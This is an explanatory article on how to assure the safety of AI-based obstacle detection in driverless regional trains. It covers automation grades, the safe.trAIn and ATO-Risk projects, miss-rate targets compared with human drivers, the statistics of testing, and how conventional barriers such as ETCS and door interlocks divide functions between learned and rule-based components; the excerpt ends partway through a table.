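# Safety architecture for a driverless regional train that uses AI for perception and decisions

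## What must a driverless regional train do without a driver?

A driverless regional train carries passengers on ordinary railway lines, past level crossings, open platforms and unfenced fields, with nobody in the cab. Railways want such trains mainly because drivers are scarce and automatic trains could run more often. Driverless metros have carried passengers for years, but for open track Zeller (2025) reported "No product available today" in *safe.trAIn*, a conference talk given for Siemens.

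Two conventional systems already perform many of the driver's tasks. Train protection, which in Europe means the European Train Control System (ETCS), brakes the train if it exceeds its permitted speed or its movement authority, the stretch of line that the signalling has cleared for it. Automatic train operation (ATO) drives the train within those limits, controlling traction and brakes, keeping to the timetable and stopping at the right point along the platform. EUG's *ERTMS/ATO Operational Requirements* (2023), a specification from the ERTMS Users Group of European railways, states that ATO "is not a safety critical system", that it may drive only where ETCS guarantees safe movement, and that another system must provide any safety function that automatic driving turns out to need.

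So the ATO software cannot simply take over the driver's task of watching the track. ETCS does not take it over either, because it works from the positions of trains and the state of the route, which a tree across the rails does not change.

### The grades of automation

Railways rank automation by Grade of Automation (GoA). *Grade of Automation*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA), defines GoA as the sharing of responsibility between staff and system.

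| Grade | Driving | Watching the track | Staff on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoA1 | Driver, under train protection | Driver | Driver in the cab |
| GoA2 | ATO, once the driver starts it | Driver | Driver in the cab |
| GoA3 | ATO | Technical system | Attendant, who can take over in an emergency |
| GoA4 | ATO | Technical system | Nobody competent to operate the train |

GoA2 on main lines is established technology. Its specifications entered European law in 2023, according to Europe's Rail, the EU's rail research partnership. Higgins (2026), in *Siemens delivers first Nordic ATO over ETCS mainline trial in Finland*, describes a train that ran at up to 100 km/h on a 19-kilometre section and stopped within 30 to 80 centimetres of its mark. GoA3 is only one grade higher, but the step is large because it removes the person looking out of the front window. On its Kashii Line in Japan, Kyushu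 Railway keeps that person by replacing the qualified driver with an attendant, who sits in the cab to look for obstacles and make emergency stops. The industry nickname for this is GoA2.5.

Many regional lines lack even ETCS, the base for GoA2. According to the lobby group Allianz pro Schiene, cited in Boursorama's *En crise, le rail allemand veut se rajeunir à l'aide de l'IA* (2026), under 2% of the German network had ETCS in 2025, against a European average of 9%. The EUG specification does not cover ATO over the older national protection systems, though it allows for reuse there.

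### Why driverless metros do not settle the case

Metro operators mostly keep obstacles off the track with tunnels, viaducts, fences and, on many lines, platform doors, so the train needs little ability to detect anything ahead of it. Obstacles can still reach the track. In May 2023, a construction crane fell onto the driverless metro line in Taichung, Taiwan, while a train stood nearby. Staff called the control centre, but a remote emergency stop would have taken 20 seconds, and the train drove off and hit the crane.

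The operator of a regional line cannot keep all obstacles off the track, because roads cross it at level crossings, walkers take short cuts over it, slopes slip and trees come down in storms. The standard behind the GoA scale, IEC's *Railway applications* (2025, the third edition of IEC 62290-1), covers urban guided transport. It does not apply to lines under specific railway regulations unless the responsible authority decides otherwise, and it leaves the safety level of each function to a risk analysis for the particular application. The grades therefore define which tasks fall to staff and which to the system, but not how well the system must perform them.

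European rules let a developer justify a new system by comparing it with a similar one that has proved safe in service. In *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, Thomas and Conrad (2025) conclude that driverless metros are not similar enough for this comparison because they run in a protected environment, and that only selected safety objectives carry over.

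### One journey, task by task

A driver starts the day in the depot by powering up the train, entering its data and checking that it works. EUG already provides for the vehicle to switch on ATO itself, and for GoA3 and GoA4 it adds automatic or remote data entry. The checks are harder to automate, but Mediafax's *Tren fără mecanic, testat cu succes în Germania* reports that a train in the German AutomatedTrain demonstration carried out its own before leaving the depot.

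A machine can check most of the conditions for departure. The doors must be confirmed closed and locked, the scheduled stopping time must have ended, no safety system may be holding the brakes on, and the ATO must have valid data for the journey and the line. At GoA2, the driver then presses a button. At GoA3, the command comes from the attendant or the trackside, and at GoA4 the train starts automatically.

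Between stations, ATO and ETCS work as they do at GoA2, but no driver is watching the line. Deutsche Bahn rule 408.2341 requires the driver at the head of a train to observe the line, signals, level crossings and overhead wire, and to look out for irregularities that could endanger the train. The EUG specification's only requirement for automating this task is that, at GoA3 and GoA4, the ATO must be able to connect to an external obstacle detection system. The specification does not cover how that system should work or how reliable it should be, and its GoA3 and GoA4 entries are for information only.

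Level crossings show how unfinished those entries are. Automatic driving continues across a protected crossing, but the table of requirements says the ATO must disengage before an unprotected one at all grades from GoA2 upwards. A GoA3 or GoA4 train must also stop whenever automatic driving is about to disengage. Taken literally, these two requirements mean that a driverless train must stop at every unprotected crossing and wait until somebody intervenes. Europe's Rail reports remote driving as a practical solution, which it tested past an unprotected crossing with its demonstrator on the Czech Kopidlno line.

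ATO can already open and close the doors at a platform, and if the train stops slightly short or long, ATO can move it into position with the doors locked. A driver or guard also looks along the train for a trapped coat or a child too near the edge. EUG lists supervising passengers on platforms among the functions to cover, but the requirements under that heading deal with door commands, displays and the positioning of freight trains.

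A driver who smells smoke or feels an unusual jolt acts on it. At GoA3 and GoA4, the ATO must instead connect to systems that detect fire, derailment, broken rails or a significant obstruction. After a fire alarm, only authorised staff may restart automatic running. The train must stop at once if a passenger pulls the alarm just after departure, while it can still stop within the platform. Reports of technical faults go to both the driver and the trackside at GoA2, but only to the trackside at GoA4.

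Europe's Rail summarises the additions for GoA3 and GoA4 as two components, a perception component that replaces the driver's eyes and an automatic processing module that replaces the driver's behaviour in an incident. Zeller lists more components for a complete system: perception, an incident prevention module with parts on the train and at the trackside, a digital map, and equipment for remote operation supported by a control centre. He identifies detecting obstacles in a natural environment as the key technical challenge.

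### safe.trAIn and its two protection aims

The German research project safe.trAIn worked on that challenge from January 2022 to March 2025. Siemens led the consortium of 17 partners, which included two Fraunhofer research institutes, the standards body DIN and three TÜV companies, which inspect and certify technical systems. *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug* ("Safe AI, taking a driverless regional train as the example"), the final report by Siemens Mobility, Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß, describes the project's scope. The partners aimed to develop a system between a laboratory system and a prototype. They tested it on a simulated railway because trial runs amid normal traffic are costly and hard to arrange. They also aimed to show how safety could be proven in principle, but not to complete a proof.

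The project gave its perception system two protection aims:

- **Persons on the track.** The system must detect people whom the train could injure or kill, such as track workers, trespassers and playing children.
- **Large obstacles that endanger passengers.** The system must detect objects heavy enough to hurt people inside the train in a collision. Zeller's examples include trees, rocks, cars, lorries, other trains, floods and landslides.

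The sources differ on where these aims come from. Meller and colleagues trace both to the existing rules for drivers, citing rule 408.2341. Zeller derives only the protection of passengers from the rules and says public acceptance will probably require the protection of people on the track. The wording of the rule supports Zeller's reading, since it covers irregularities that could endanger the train, and a trespasser seldom does. If today's railway does not formally rely on drivers to save people on the track, then requiring a driverless train to detect them sets a higher standard than the one drivers must meet.

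Thomas and Conrad add a goal that conflicts with the two protection aims, which is that the train should avoid unjustified emergency braking. A detector would be useless if it stopped the train for every plastic bag, even though it would meet both protection aims.

Turning a driver's duty into a specification was awkward because the rules for drivers rely on judgement and common sense. A driver needs no definition of an "irregularity", but for a machine the project had to specify the size and reflectivity of the objects it must detect, at what distance and in what light it must detect them, and which objects require a reaction.

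### Hazards, integrity levels and operating conditions

Railway safety engineering starts from hazards, which are conditions that could lead to an accident, such as a train continuing at full speed towards a car on a crossing. Engineers list the hazards, estimate how often each may arise, and assign the functions that prevent them a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. In EN 50129, the European standard for safety-related signalling electronics, a SIL 1 function must fail dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours (10⁻⁵ per hour). The limit is ten times stricter at each further level, at 10⁻⁶ per hour for SIL 2, 10⁻⁷ for SIL 3 and 10⁻⁸ for SIL 4, or once in more than 11,000 years of continuous running. Basic integrity, the level below SIL 1, requires orderly, documented development but does not support a claim to a failure rate as low as SIL 1's. For obstacle detection, safe.trAIn set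 a target per obstacle rather than per hour, a miss rate of 1%.

Hourly failure rates suit hardware, which wears out and breaks at random. A software fault, by contrast, is present from the first day and causes a failure whenever an input triggers it. For software, the SIL therefore governs the method of development, and higher levels require stricter specification, testing and review.

All such claims hold only within the operational design domain (ODD), which specifies the routes, speeds, weather and light conditions, and objects the train may meet. Outside the ODD, the train must slow down, run under human supervision or leave automatic operation. safe.trAIn drew up a railway vocabulary for these conditions, which was published as a German specification, DIN DKE SPEC 99004.

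### What a learned component is, and why it resists assurance

A conventional component follows rules that somebody wrote, whereas a learned component gets its behaviour from training on data. For example, a neural network that finds people in camera images is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose output depends on numerical parameters, often millions of them. Its developers don't write rules for what a person looks like. They run the network on images in which people have marked the pedestrians, measure how far its output is from the marks, adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this many times.

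Machine learning is attractive for obstacle detection because nobody has a rule that covers every way a person can appear near the track. A person may stand, crouch, push a bicycle or lie half hidden behind a signal cabinet in a dark coat at dusk. Thomas and Conrad call detection and classification difficult to formalise, and Meller and colleagues consider conventional automation insufficient for the task. Zeller is more careful and only assumes, based on the current state of the art, that obstacle detection needs machine learning. That caution is sensible because the safe.trAIn design also contains an object detector that uses no AI. The case for machine learning is strongest when the train must identify an object, and weaker when it only has to detect that something large is in the way.

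The usual software assurance methods assume that people can read the program. Thomas and Conrad, drawing on earlier aviation work by Dmitriev and colleagues, describe three points where these methods fail.

The first is traceability. In a conventional program, an assessor can trace a requirement, such as braking when the train exceeds the speed limit, to the lines of code that implement it. The assessor cannot trace "detect a crouching person" to particular parameters among the millions in an AI model.

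Code coverage also fails as a measure of how well a neural network has been tested. Testers of ordinary software measure how much of the code their tests have run, since an untested branch may hide unintended behaviour. A neural network has hardly any branches, so nearly every image passes through the same arithmetic. One randomly chosen image can therefore produce an excellent coverage score, but testers can infer almost nothing from that score about how the network will treat the next image.

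Verification is harder because reviewers cannot tell whether a neural network's parameters are accurate or consistent by reading them. They can still test the network on images that were not used to train it, and Thomas and Conrad accept that such tests meet some of the standards' verification objectives.

The railway standards offer little help here. The safe.trAIn partners reviewed more than 80 standards, drafts and other sources and found that there was too little experience behind most of them to support a clear recommendation for any given SIL. Published accounts disagree about EN 50716, the European standard for railway software. Meller and colleagues report that it expressly recommends against AI, while Thomas and Conrad find that it mentions AI without guidance on when or how to use it.

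Thomas and Conrad propose a partial remedy: dividing the ODD into many small, precisely described pieces. Developers could check that the training data represent each piece and test the network on it separately, which would restore some of the link between requirements and tests. They know of no generally accepted substitute for structural coverage. They think a learned component might reach basic integrity, or perhaps an initial safety integrity level, with such measures and good control of the training data. Most safety-critical uses require a higher level, so the components around it have to make up the difference.

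## How reliable must obstacle detection be?

Any target for the obstacle detector's miss rate has to come from the procedure European law sets for judging changes to the railway, because the law sets no rate itself. That procedure, the common safety method for risk assessment (CSM-RA) in Implementing Regulation 402/2013, applies in full when a change affects safety and the company proposing it judges it significant. Removing the driver is plainly such a change.

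For each hazard, the company may accept the risk on one of three grounds. It can follow a code of practice that is generally recognised in the railway sector, relevant to the hazard and open to inspection by the independent assessor. Under the regulation, the risk is then acceptable and needs no further analysis. Alternatively, the company can show that the new system is at least as safe as a reference system. The reference system must have proved safe in use, still qualify for approval today, and have similar functions, interfaces and surroundings. If neither ground is available, the company must make an explicit risk estimation, working out how severe the accident could be, what else might prevent it, and how often the function may therefore fail.

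Codes of practice contain very little on obstacle detection on open track. The obvious reference system is the human driver, and explicit risk estimation produces a safety integrity level.

### How ATO-Risk sorted the hazards

The German Centre for Rail Traffic Research (DZSF), part of the Federal Railway Authority, commissioned the ATO-Risk study to derive acceptance criteria for GoA3 and GoA4. Braband, Kinas and colleagues describe the study in a paper in *Scientific Railway Signalling Symposium 2023*, edited by Oetting and Milius (2023). They listed the functions of a driverless train and chose a basis for accepting each hazard.

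| Hazard | Ground for acceptance | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Fire or smoke on board | Code of practice (EN 45545) | Prescribed places for fire detectors |
| Person on the track at a platform, train arriving | Code of practice (VDV 399, used for the driverless Nuremberg metro) | SIL 1, with a ball 30 cm across as the smallest test object |
| Person on the track at a platform, train passing through | Explicit estimation, because metros do not pass platforms at such speeds | A tolerable failure rate |
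| Trespasser or suicidal person on open track | Code of practice (laws against entering the railway) | Best possible detection, with no numerical target |
| Child, disabled or impaired person, or someone who has slipped onto open track | Explicit estimation | A tolerable failure rate |
| Track worker | Explicit estimation, partly code of practice | A tolerable failure rate, plus existing rules |
| Object on open track | Explicit estimation | A tolerable failure rate |

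The treatment of trespassers is the most debatable entry. German law bars unauthorised people from railway land and gives trains priority at level crossings. Because these laws are public, recognised and relevant, the team accepted them as a code of practice that sufficiently reduces the risk. That may satisfy the regulation, but it leaves out most of the people killed in railway accidents. According to Eurostat's *Railway safety statistics in the EU* (2025), 750 people died in such accidents in the EU in 2024, and 65.6% of them (about 490) were unauthorised people on the tracks. Some were presumably children or confused people, whom ATO-Risk does count. In practice, a camera cannot check whether somebody is allowed on the tracks, and safe.trAIn included trespassers in its protection aim.

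For the explicit estimates, the team used the Risk Score Matrix from the German pre-standard DIN VDE V 0831-103. The analyst uses typical events described in words to pick the class of accident that a failure could cause, then accounts for barriers that might still prevent the accident. The matrix converts the result into a tolerable functional failure rate (TFFR), in dangerous failures per hour, which corresponds to a SIL. The team chose this partly qualitative method because Germany has too little accident data to estimate all the parameters of a fully numerical one.

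Thomas and Conrad report that Braband and colleagues, in a companion article, set integrity levels for selected driving functions at SIL 1 and above, reaching SIL 3 in exceptional cases. The levels are the same whether or not the function uses AI.

The ATO-Risk team checked its results against accident statistics, a general criterion for tolerable mortality and two estimates of human error. The team reports agreement to within an order of magnitude, but also considerable deviations from the older human-error method, which it says still need investigation. An order of magnitude is one SIL, so the check can catch a gross error but cannot determine whether a function belongs at SIL 1 or SIL 2.

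### From failures per hour to misses per obstacle

safe.trAIn started from ATO-Risk but expressed its 1% target as a probability of failure on demand (PFD), where a demand is an encounter with an obstacle that the train ought to detect. Zeller equates the PFD with one minus recall, a standard measure in machine learning:

recall = obstacles detected ÷ (obstacles detected + obstacles missed)

A detector that finds 990 of 1,000 obstacles has a recall of 99% and a PFD of 1%. The project planned to measure recall offline by running the perception system on recorded or simulated scenarios in which the true position of every obstacle is known. Recall does not measure false alarms, so the target only makes sense alongside a limit on unjustified braking.

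The two accounts of the 1% give it different legal bases. Zeller presents it as a comparison with a reference system, under the heading "overall as good as driver", whereas Thomas and Conrad place it under explicit risk estimation, as an extension of Braband's work. An assessor would want to know which basis applies, because a comparison needs evidence about drivers and an explicit estimate needs evidence about accidents and barriers. Zeller attributes the number to ATO-Risk "and further analysis" but does not show how it was derived.

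The reason for counting per demand is that regional trains rarely meet obstacles. An hourly rate mixes two quantities, how often obstacles appear and how often the detector misses them, and the developer controls only the miss rate. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a train meets one relevant obstacle in every 10,000 operating hours, a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour. With a PFD of 1%, the rate of missed obstacles is

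10⁻⁴ per hour × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶ per hour.

A fleet running 200,000 hours a year would then meet 20 obstacles a year and miss one about every five years. With the camera unplugged, it would miss all 20, but the miss rate would still be only 10⁻⁴ per hour, or one miss in more than a year of continuous running by a single train. A long period without an accident is therefore very weak evidence that a detector works if the detector has met few obstacles.

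The conversion also shows how much depends on the line. The same 1% detector gives these results:

| Assumed encounters (illustrative) | Missed obstacles per hour at a PFD of 1% |
|---|---|
| One in 10,000 hours | 10⁻⁶ |
| One in 1,000 hours | 10⁻⁵ |
| One in 100 hours | 10⁻⁴ |

A figure of 10⁻⁶ per hour falls within the SIL 1 range, but it does not make the detector a SIL 1 component. The figure is low mostly because obstacles are rare, not because the detector was developed rigorously.

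Real encounter rates are hard to find because nobody records most of the occasions when a train stops in time. *Analysis of the Safety Level of Obstacle Detection in Autonomous Railway Vehicles* (Rosić, Stamenković et al., 2022) presents a survey of 68 Serbian train drivers with an average of 21.7 years of service, who together reported 688 collisions and near misses with people, trains, road users at level crossings and dangerous objects. If these totals cover whole careers, each driver had one such event about every two years on average. Assuming 1,000 hours a year at the controls, that is one in roughly 2,100 hours, and a 1% PFD would give about 5 × 10⁻⁶ missed obstacles per hour. The estimate is crude because many drivers gave approximate frequencies from memory, but it suggests that one encounter in 10,000 hours may be optimistic for an unfenced line.

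The main published safety analysis from R2DATO, the European programme on automated trains, contains no figure to compare with the 1%. That analysis, *Safety analysis for ATO functions* (Foreste, Viacava and colleagues, 2025), covers the modules that drive the train and handle incidents, and leaves perception to a separate work package, 8.2. The December 2025 revision still lists combining the two analyses as a next step.

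### What is known about drivers

Requiring obstacle detection to be "as good as a driver" only makes sense with a figure for the driver's reliability, and published figures range from near perfection to frequent failure.

The favourable figures come from human reliability analysis, in which analysts classify a task, look up an error probability for that kind of task and adjust it for the working conditions. ATO-Risk applied two such methods to an average driver facing an obstacle that is clearly recognisable as one. The first, which Hinzen published in 1993 using figures that originated in the nuclear industry, gives 2 errors in 1,000. ATO-Risk halved this to 1 in 1,000 because Hinzen had deliberately assumed rather error-prone people. That assumption is cautious when the human is a safeguard, but it sets too easy a standard when a machine must match the human.

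The second method, the British railway industry's RARA, starts from a simple response to a warning and adjusts for the short time available, the lack of anyone checking the driver and the effects of shift work. It gives between 2.9 and 8.6 errors in 1,000. When the driver cannot tell at once whether an object matters, the two methods' results differ by up to two orders of magnitude. RARA then gives error probabilities of up to one, meaning that the driver is almost sure to get it wrong. The team considers RARA more realistic here because Hinzen's method mostly leaves out visual perception.

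On these estimates, safe.trAIn's 1% is slightly more lenient than the driver's performance with obvious obstacles and much stricter than his with doubtful ones. Whether it is "overall as good" as the driver depends on how often each kind of obstacle occurs.

Thomas and Conrad also mention an assumed human error probability of 10⁻³ per hour, which they attribute to simplistic approaches. They say it would lead to comparatively high safety objectives, but that depends on the unit. ATO-Risk's figure of 10⁻³ applies to each action, so with one obstacle in 10,000 hours it implies 10⁻⁷ misses per hour, which is indeed demanding. A limit of 10⁻³ per hour would be 10,000 times looser, and looser than SIL 1.

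### Collisions that drivers avoid

Accident records suggest that drivers perform much worse than this. *Analysing Railway Accidents* (Lahneche, Haag et al., 2024) estimates that drivers avoid only 28% of collisions in good visibility (range 16% to 40%) and 12% across all conditions.

They had no records of near misses, so they inferred the number of obstacles from the accidents. A European operator had supplied a list of 921 accidents in one region since January 2022, of which 611 had a usable location. The method rests on three assumptions:

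1. Obstacles are equally common in good and poor visibility.
2. A collision happens whenever there is an obstacle and the driver reacts too late, and never otherwise.
3. At night and in curves, the driver can never stop in time.

If all three hold, the accident rate in poor visibility equals the rate at which obstacles appear, and any shortfall in good visibility is the driver's doing. Trains did 41.55% of their running by day on straight track, but only 33.72% of the accidents happened there. The share of collisions avoided is then

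1 − (33.72 ÷ 41.55) ÷ (66.28 ÷ 58.45) ≈ 28%.

The study's assumptions are strong, and two of them probably make drivers look worse than they are. Walkers and road vehicles are probably more common by day. If so, drivers met more obstacles in good visibility than the method assumes, and avoided more of them. The study also treats drivers as helpless on any bend with a radius below 10 kilometres, though a driver can see a long way along the gentler ones. Lahneche and colleagues list the equal treatment of all curves as a limitation. Four of the six authors work for Futurail, a Munich company that develops driverless trains and would benefit from a low human benchmark.

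The Serbian survey by Rosić and colleagues suggests the opposite. Drivers reported 53 collisions with people and 255 near misses, so about five in six of these encounters ended without a collision. For objects that could endanger the train, the share was two in three. But a near miss does not show that the driver prevented a collision, since the person may have stepped aside, perhaps after hearing the horn. The true figure could lie almost anywhere between the two studies' estimates.

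A low avoidance rate would not mean that drivers fail to notice obstacles. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) collects measurements of how far away people detect objects on the track. In one set of German field experiments, people detected a person in ordinary clothing at 240 metres by day, a car at 300 metres and a person in a safety jacket at 400 metres. At night, the distance fell below 60 metres for a person or a car. Japanese accident statistics give median distances of 60 metres for trees and 30 metres for fallen rocks.

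A train at normal speed cannot stop within such distances. At an illustrative deceleration of 1 m/s², it needs about 390 metres to stop from 100 km/h and nearly 1,000 metres from 160 km/h. If a driver saw a person 240 metres ahead and braked instantly from 100 km/h, the train would still hit the person at about 60 km/h.

This explains how the same driver can have an error rate of a few in 1,000 and still avoid only a minority of collisions. Human reliability analysis measures how often he responds to an obstacle he can clearly see, while the accident study measures how often the train stops before reaching it. A machine could likewise meet a 1% PFD and still run into most of what it detects, if detection at 50 metres counted as a success. Zeller says that hits and misses must be judged against the definition of the safety function, so the definition has to include a distance. That distance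 affects the outcome of an encounter at least as much as the PFD does.

### Whether "as good as a driver" can be measured, and whether it is enough

Tagiew and Balaji, who work for the DZSF, argue that the driver is a legitimate reference system under the CSM-RA. The regulation requires similar functions and interfaces, so a system doesn't have to reproduce all of a driver's abilities. They report a consensus that ordinary colour cameras are similar to the human eye. A camera-based system would then need a fairly simple comparison with the driver for each function. If the inputs are not similar, the developer must show at least equal safety through another reference system, a code of practice or an explicit estimate. This seems to apply to lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

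ATO-Risk, also a DZSF project, held that no reference system existed for detecting people on open track, and used the driver only to check its explicit estimates. The difference is over whether anyone has measured drivers' performance well enough to use it as a reference. Tagiew and Balaji rank safety records as the most realistic source of such data, followed by simulator studies, field experiments and, last, human reliability analysis. Operators seldom publish their safety records, and ATO-Risk's error probabilities come from human reliability analysis.

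The DZSF funded a second project, ATO-Sense, in which qualified drivers watched for obstacles in two simulators. Tagiew and Balaji describe the public dataset of 711 measurements, 424 from 25 drivers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and 287 from 18 drivers at the Technical University of Berlin. Bright orange or duller brown cubes, with sides of 90 or 180 centimetres, appeared on or beside straight track about 800 metres ahead. The simulated train travelled at 40, 100 or 160 km/h. The drivers sounded the horn when they saw a cube, and the experimenters recorded the reaction time and the remaining distance.

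These data can support a target for how quickly or how far ahead a machine must detect something, but not yet for how often it may miss, because neither the project report nor the cleaned data gives the number of cubes that the drivers overlooked. Tagiew and Balaji note that this number is obviously not zero and suggest deriving it from the raw data or from new experiments. The drivers also presumably watched more closely than they would in service, because they could expect a cube every few minutes. A typical DLR run had eight cubes in about 35 minutes, whereas a driver in service may go years between obstacles.

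A German standards group has been using such evidence to write DIN SPEC 91516, which covers human performance as a basis for specifying AI in automatic train operation. It was still in preparation when Thomas and Conrad (2025) and Tagiew and Balaji (2025) wrote about it.

Rosić and colleagues argue on legal grounds that matching the driver is enough. EU railway law aims to preserve the existing level of safety, and they see no strong argument for demanding more of a detector than of the person it replaces. They favour the principle known by the French acronym GAME, under which a new system must be at least as safe overall as existing ones. The ATO-Risk team likewise aimed for a safety level no lower than today's, and expects to exceed it because its estimates were cautious.

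Thomas and Conrad, however, take the low avoidance rate found by Lahneche and colleagues as a strong sign that the industry should reconsider the driver as a benchmark. If drivers avoid only 28% of collisions in good visibility, a machine that avoided 30% would pass, but the public would be unlikely to accept it after the first death. An overall average can also hide a serious weakness. A detector might do better than the driver at night, when the driver sees almost nothing, but worse with children by day, and every train in the fleet would share the fault. Driver performance is therefore a reasonable minimum, but a usable target also needs a required distance and separate limits for the conditions and people that matter most.

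### Demonstrating a 1% miss rate

Proving that a detector meets the 1% looks easy on paper. Suppose its true PFD is exactly 1%. The chance that it detects one obstacle is 0.99, and the chance that it detects *n* independent obstacles in a row is 0.99ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the PFD is no worse than 1%, a run without a miss must be so long that a 1% detector would achieve it no more than 5% of the time:

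0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

So 299 encounters without a miss are enough. This calculation and the variations below are illustrative, not an approved test plan. A test planned to allow one miss needs 473 encounters. Showing a PFD of 0.1%, which is near the stricter estimate for drivers, takes 2,995 encounters without a miss.

Aiming only just to meet the target is a poor strategy for the developer, because even a detector with a true PFD of 0.5%, half the permitted maximum, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 encounters without a miss. At 0.1%, the chance rises to 74%.

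At one obstacle per 10,000 hours, collecting 299 encounters in service would take about three million operating hours. Developers therefore have to stage or simulate them, which makes it difficult to ensure that the encounters are independent and representative.

Encounters are independent if, for a given PFD, knowing the result of one doesn't help predict the result of another. A camera taking 25 pictures a second collects 300 pictures of the same person in 12 seconds, but they count as one encounter, because a detector that fails on that person's dark coat will probably fail in nearly all of them. Three hundred approaches to the same dummy on the same afternoon are hardly better, because the light and background are also the same. Developers can also spoil a test set by using it repeatedly. Once they have adjusted the network to correct its mistakes on 299 encounters, a perfect score on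 the same 299 is no longer evidence of how it will perform on new ones.

A representative test contains obstacles and conditions in the proportions in which the train will meet them. Suppose that one encounter in ten involves a crouching person at dusk, and that the detector misses 20% of these but nothing else. Its true PFD is then 2%, twice the limit. A test that uses only standing people in daylight will not reveal this, however many encounters it includes.

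The correct proportions are largely unknown, because railways record collisions far more completely than near misses. A developer can avoid relying on them by requiring 1% separately in each important condition, but ten conditions then need 2,990 encounters without a miss, and someone must still choose the conditions. The ATO-Risk team concluded that thresholds for AI perception must be set case by case, using a database of test cases that is demonstrably representative and covers all relevant scenarios. No such database exists for open track. The DZSF is funding work until April 2027 on which situations an automated train should be able to handle. DLR's *ATO application scenarios*, which describes that project, promises a method for scenario-based testing but no final set of executable test cases.

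## Which functions stay conventional and which may be learned?

Because the miss rate of a learned detector is so hard to demonstrate, it makes sense to rely on the detector as little as possible. Designers can use machine learning only for functions that written rules cannot perform, and back those functions with independent conventional barriers so that one failure does not cause an accident.

The door interlock is a simple example of a function to keep conventional. European rules for rolling stock already require it to cut traction unless all the doors are closed and locked. The rule is simple enough for engineers to test every combination of inputs. A neural network could probably judge from camera images whether the doors are closed, but its errors would be harder to find and it would have no advantage over the interlock. The interlock also works regardless of who or what is driving.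 If the ATO commands power with a door open, the train stays where it is, whether the fault is in software, hardware or a trained model.

This also shortens the safety argument. An assessor who accepts the interlock needs to worry much less about how the driving software might start the train too early. Developers can also retrain a detector without reopening the safety case for the doors, provided the detector doesn't affect them.

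ETCS does the same job on a larger scale, because it enforces its limits whatever the cause of the driving error. It is the strongest conventional barrier on the train and covers almost every driving mistake, but it cannot react to obstacles such as a fallen tree, which are the hazard developers want machine learning to handle.

A learned detector can still create a hazard in this arrangement, even though it can only slow the train down and cannot raise the speed limit or override ETCS. When it reports nothing, the train continues at the speed ETCS allows, so missing a tree on the track has the same effect as giving permission to proceed.

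### The four modules in R2DATO

In their safety analysis, Foreste and colleagues describe how the R2DATO specification for GoA3 and GoA4 divides the work of the driver and attendant among four on-board modules. They assume that driverless trains run only in two ETCS modes, Full Supervision and On Sight. In Full Supervision, ETCS has all the data it needs to supervise speed and distance. In On Sight, the track ahead may be occupied, and today the driver must be ready to stop short of any obstacle. A driverless train in On Sight would therefore rely heavily on its perception, although at low speed.

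The automatic driving module (ADM) builds on the on-board ATO unit already specified for GoA2. It works out the most economical speed that keeps to the timetable, commands traction and brakes, requests the holding brake at a stop, and starts door opening and closing. It calculates its maximum speed from the limits ETCS supplies.

The automatic processing module (APM) takes over what the driver and attendant do when something goes wrong. It monitors the fire alarm, passenger alarm, doors and technical faults, and selects the response. Some responses are immediate ("reflexive"), while others follow an evaluation of the incident, in cooperation with a trackside incident manager. The APM can also sound the horn, set the direction of running, start coupling and switch off the device that checks whether a driver is alert.

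The repository fetches the timetable, line data and train data from the trackside, shares them with the other modules and reports incidents back. It does not command any equipment. Perception gathers information from the train's surroundings and passes it to the APM, which decides how to react. Perception therefore has no direct control over the brakes, even if it relies heavily on neural networks.

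None of the published functions of the ADM, the APM or the repository requires machine learning. Most compare values, follow procedures or pass on data. Developers can therefore confine machine learning to perception, though they could also use it in the other modules, for instance to save energy.

safe.trAIn drew a similar line inside the task of watching the track. As Meller and colleagues explain, the project divided the area ahead of the train into three zones. The system tracks objects in the outer observation zone without reacting to them. An object in the warning zone, closer to the space the train will sweep through, makes the system prepare for a possible precaution or emergency procedure. Any object in the danger zone triggers an immediate safety reaction. The operator also has to draw up one list of objects that require a reaction and another of objects that do not. Once a detector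 has supplied an object's type and position, conventional software can apply the zones and lists.

The limit of this approach is that a correct rule cannot repair a wrong input. Foreste and colleagues note that one safety function may consist of detection by perception and reaction by the APM, and that the two are hard to separate from a safety perspective. Suppose, as an illustration, that the detector misses 1% of obstacles and the reaction fails in one case out of 10,000. The train then fails to respond in

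1 − 0.99 × 0.9999 ≈ 1.01%

of encounters. Making the reaction a hundred times more reliable would change almost nothing. Conventional reaction logic is still worth having, because it keeps a second source of doubt out of the safety case, but it leaves the original 1% where it was.

### How the R2DATO analysis assigns integrity levels

The analysis by Foreste and colleagues (D8.3 in the programme) covers the ADM, the APM and the repository. Its method shows how conventional barriers reduce the integrity a function needs.

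For every output of every function, the analysts asked what would happen if it came when it should not, was missing, came too early or too late, or was wrong. They traced the effects of each failure from the function to its module, then to the train and the railway. For example, an excessive traction request from the ADM could make the train go too fast and derail.

They then classified the resulting hazard by the worst accident it could cause. Each class has an initial tolerable functional failure rate (TFFR), which applies if nothing stands between the failure and the accident. European law supplies the first two values and the analysts added the others:

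- 10⁻⁹ per hour for accidents with multiple deaths
- 10⁻⁷ per hour for accidents that affect very few people but kill at least one
- 10⁻⁶ per hour for accidents that can cause injuries but not deaths
- 10⁻⁵ per hour for accidents that can cause only minor injuries.

Foreste and colleagues next looked for grounds for accepting each risk. They accepted the ETCS specifications as a code of practice that completely controls overspeed and violations of the movement authority. They found no suitable reference system for any hazard, so for most hazards they had to estimate the risk explicitly, giving credit for barriers outside the three modules.

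These barriers may be technical, such as the door interlock, or human, such as an attendant who checks that everybody has left a train before it goes out of service. For human barriers, the method takes account of the task, the working conditions and the level of stress. A physical circumstance can also count as a barrier. For example, a train standing without its holding brake will roll away only if the track slopes.

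In the simplest case, the calculation is a division. If a failure could cause an accident with multiple deaths, and an independent barrier would fail to stop it once in 100 times, the function may fail at a rate of

10⁻⁹ per hour ÷ 0.01 = 10⁻⁷ per hour.

That lowers the requirement from SIL 4 to SIL 2. The figures are illustrative, but the division is valid only if the function and the barrier are independent. If both rely on the same speed sensor and it is faulty, they fail together.

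Three functions from the annexes show the range of results:

| Function and module | Example of a hazard | Examples of barriers listed | Final TFFR per hour | Resulting level |
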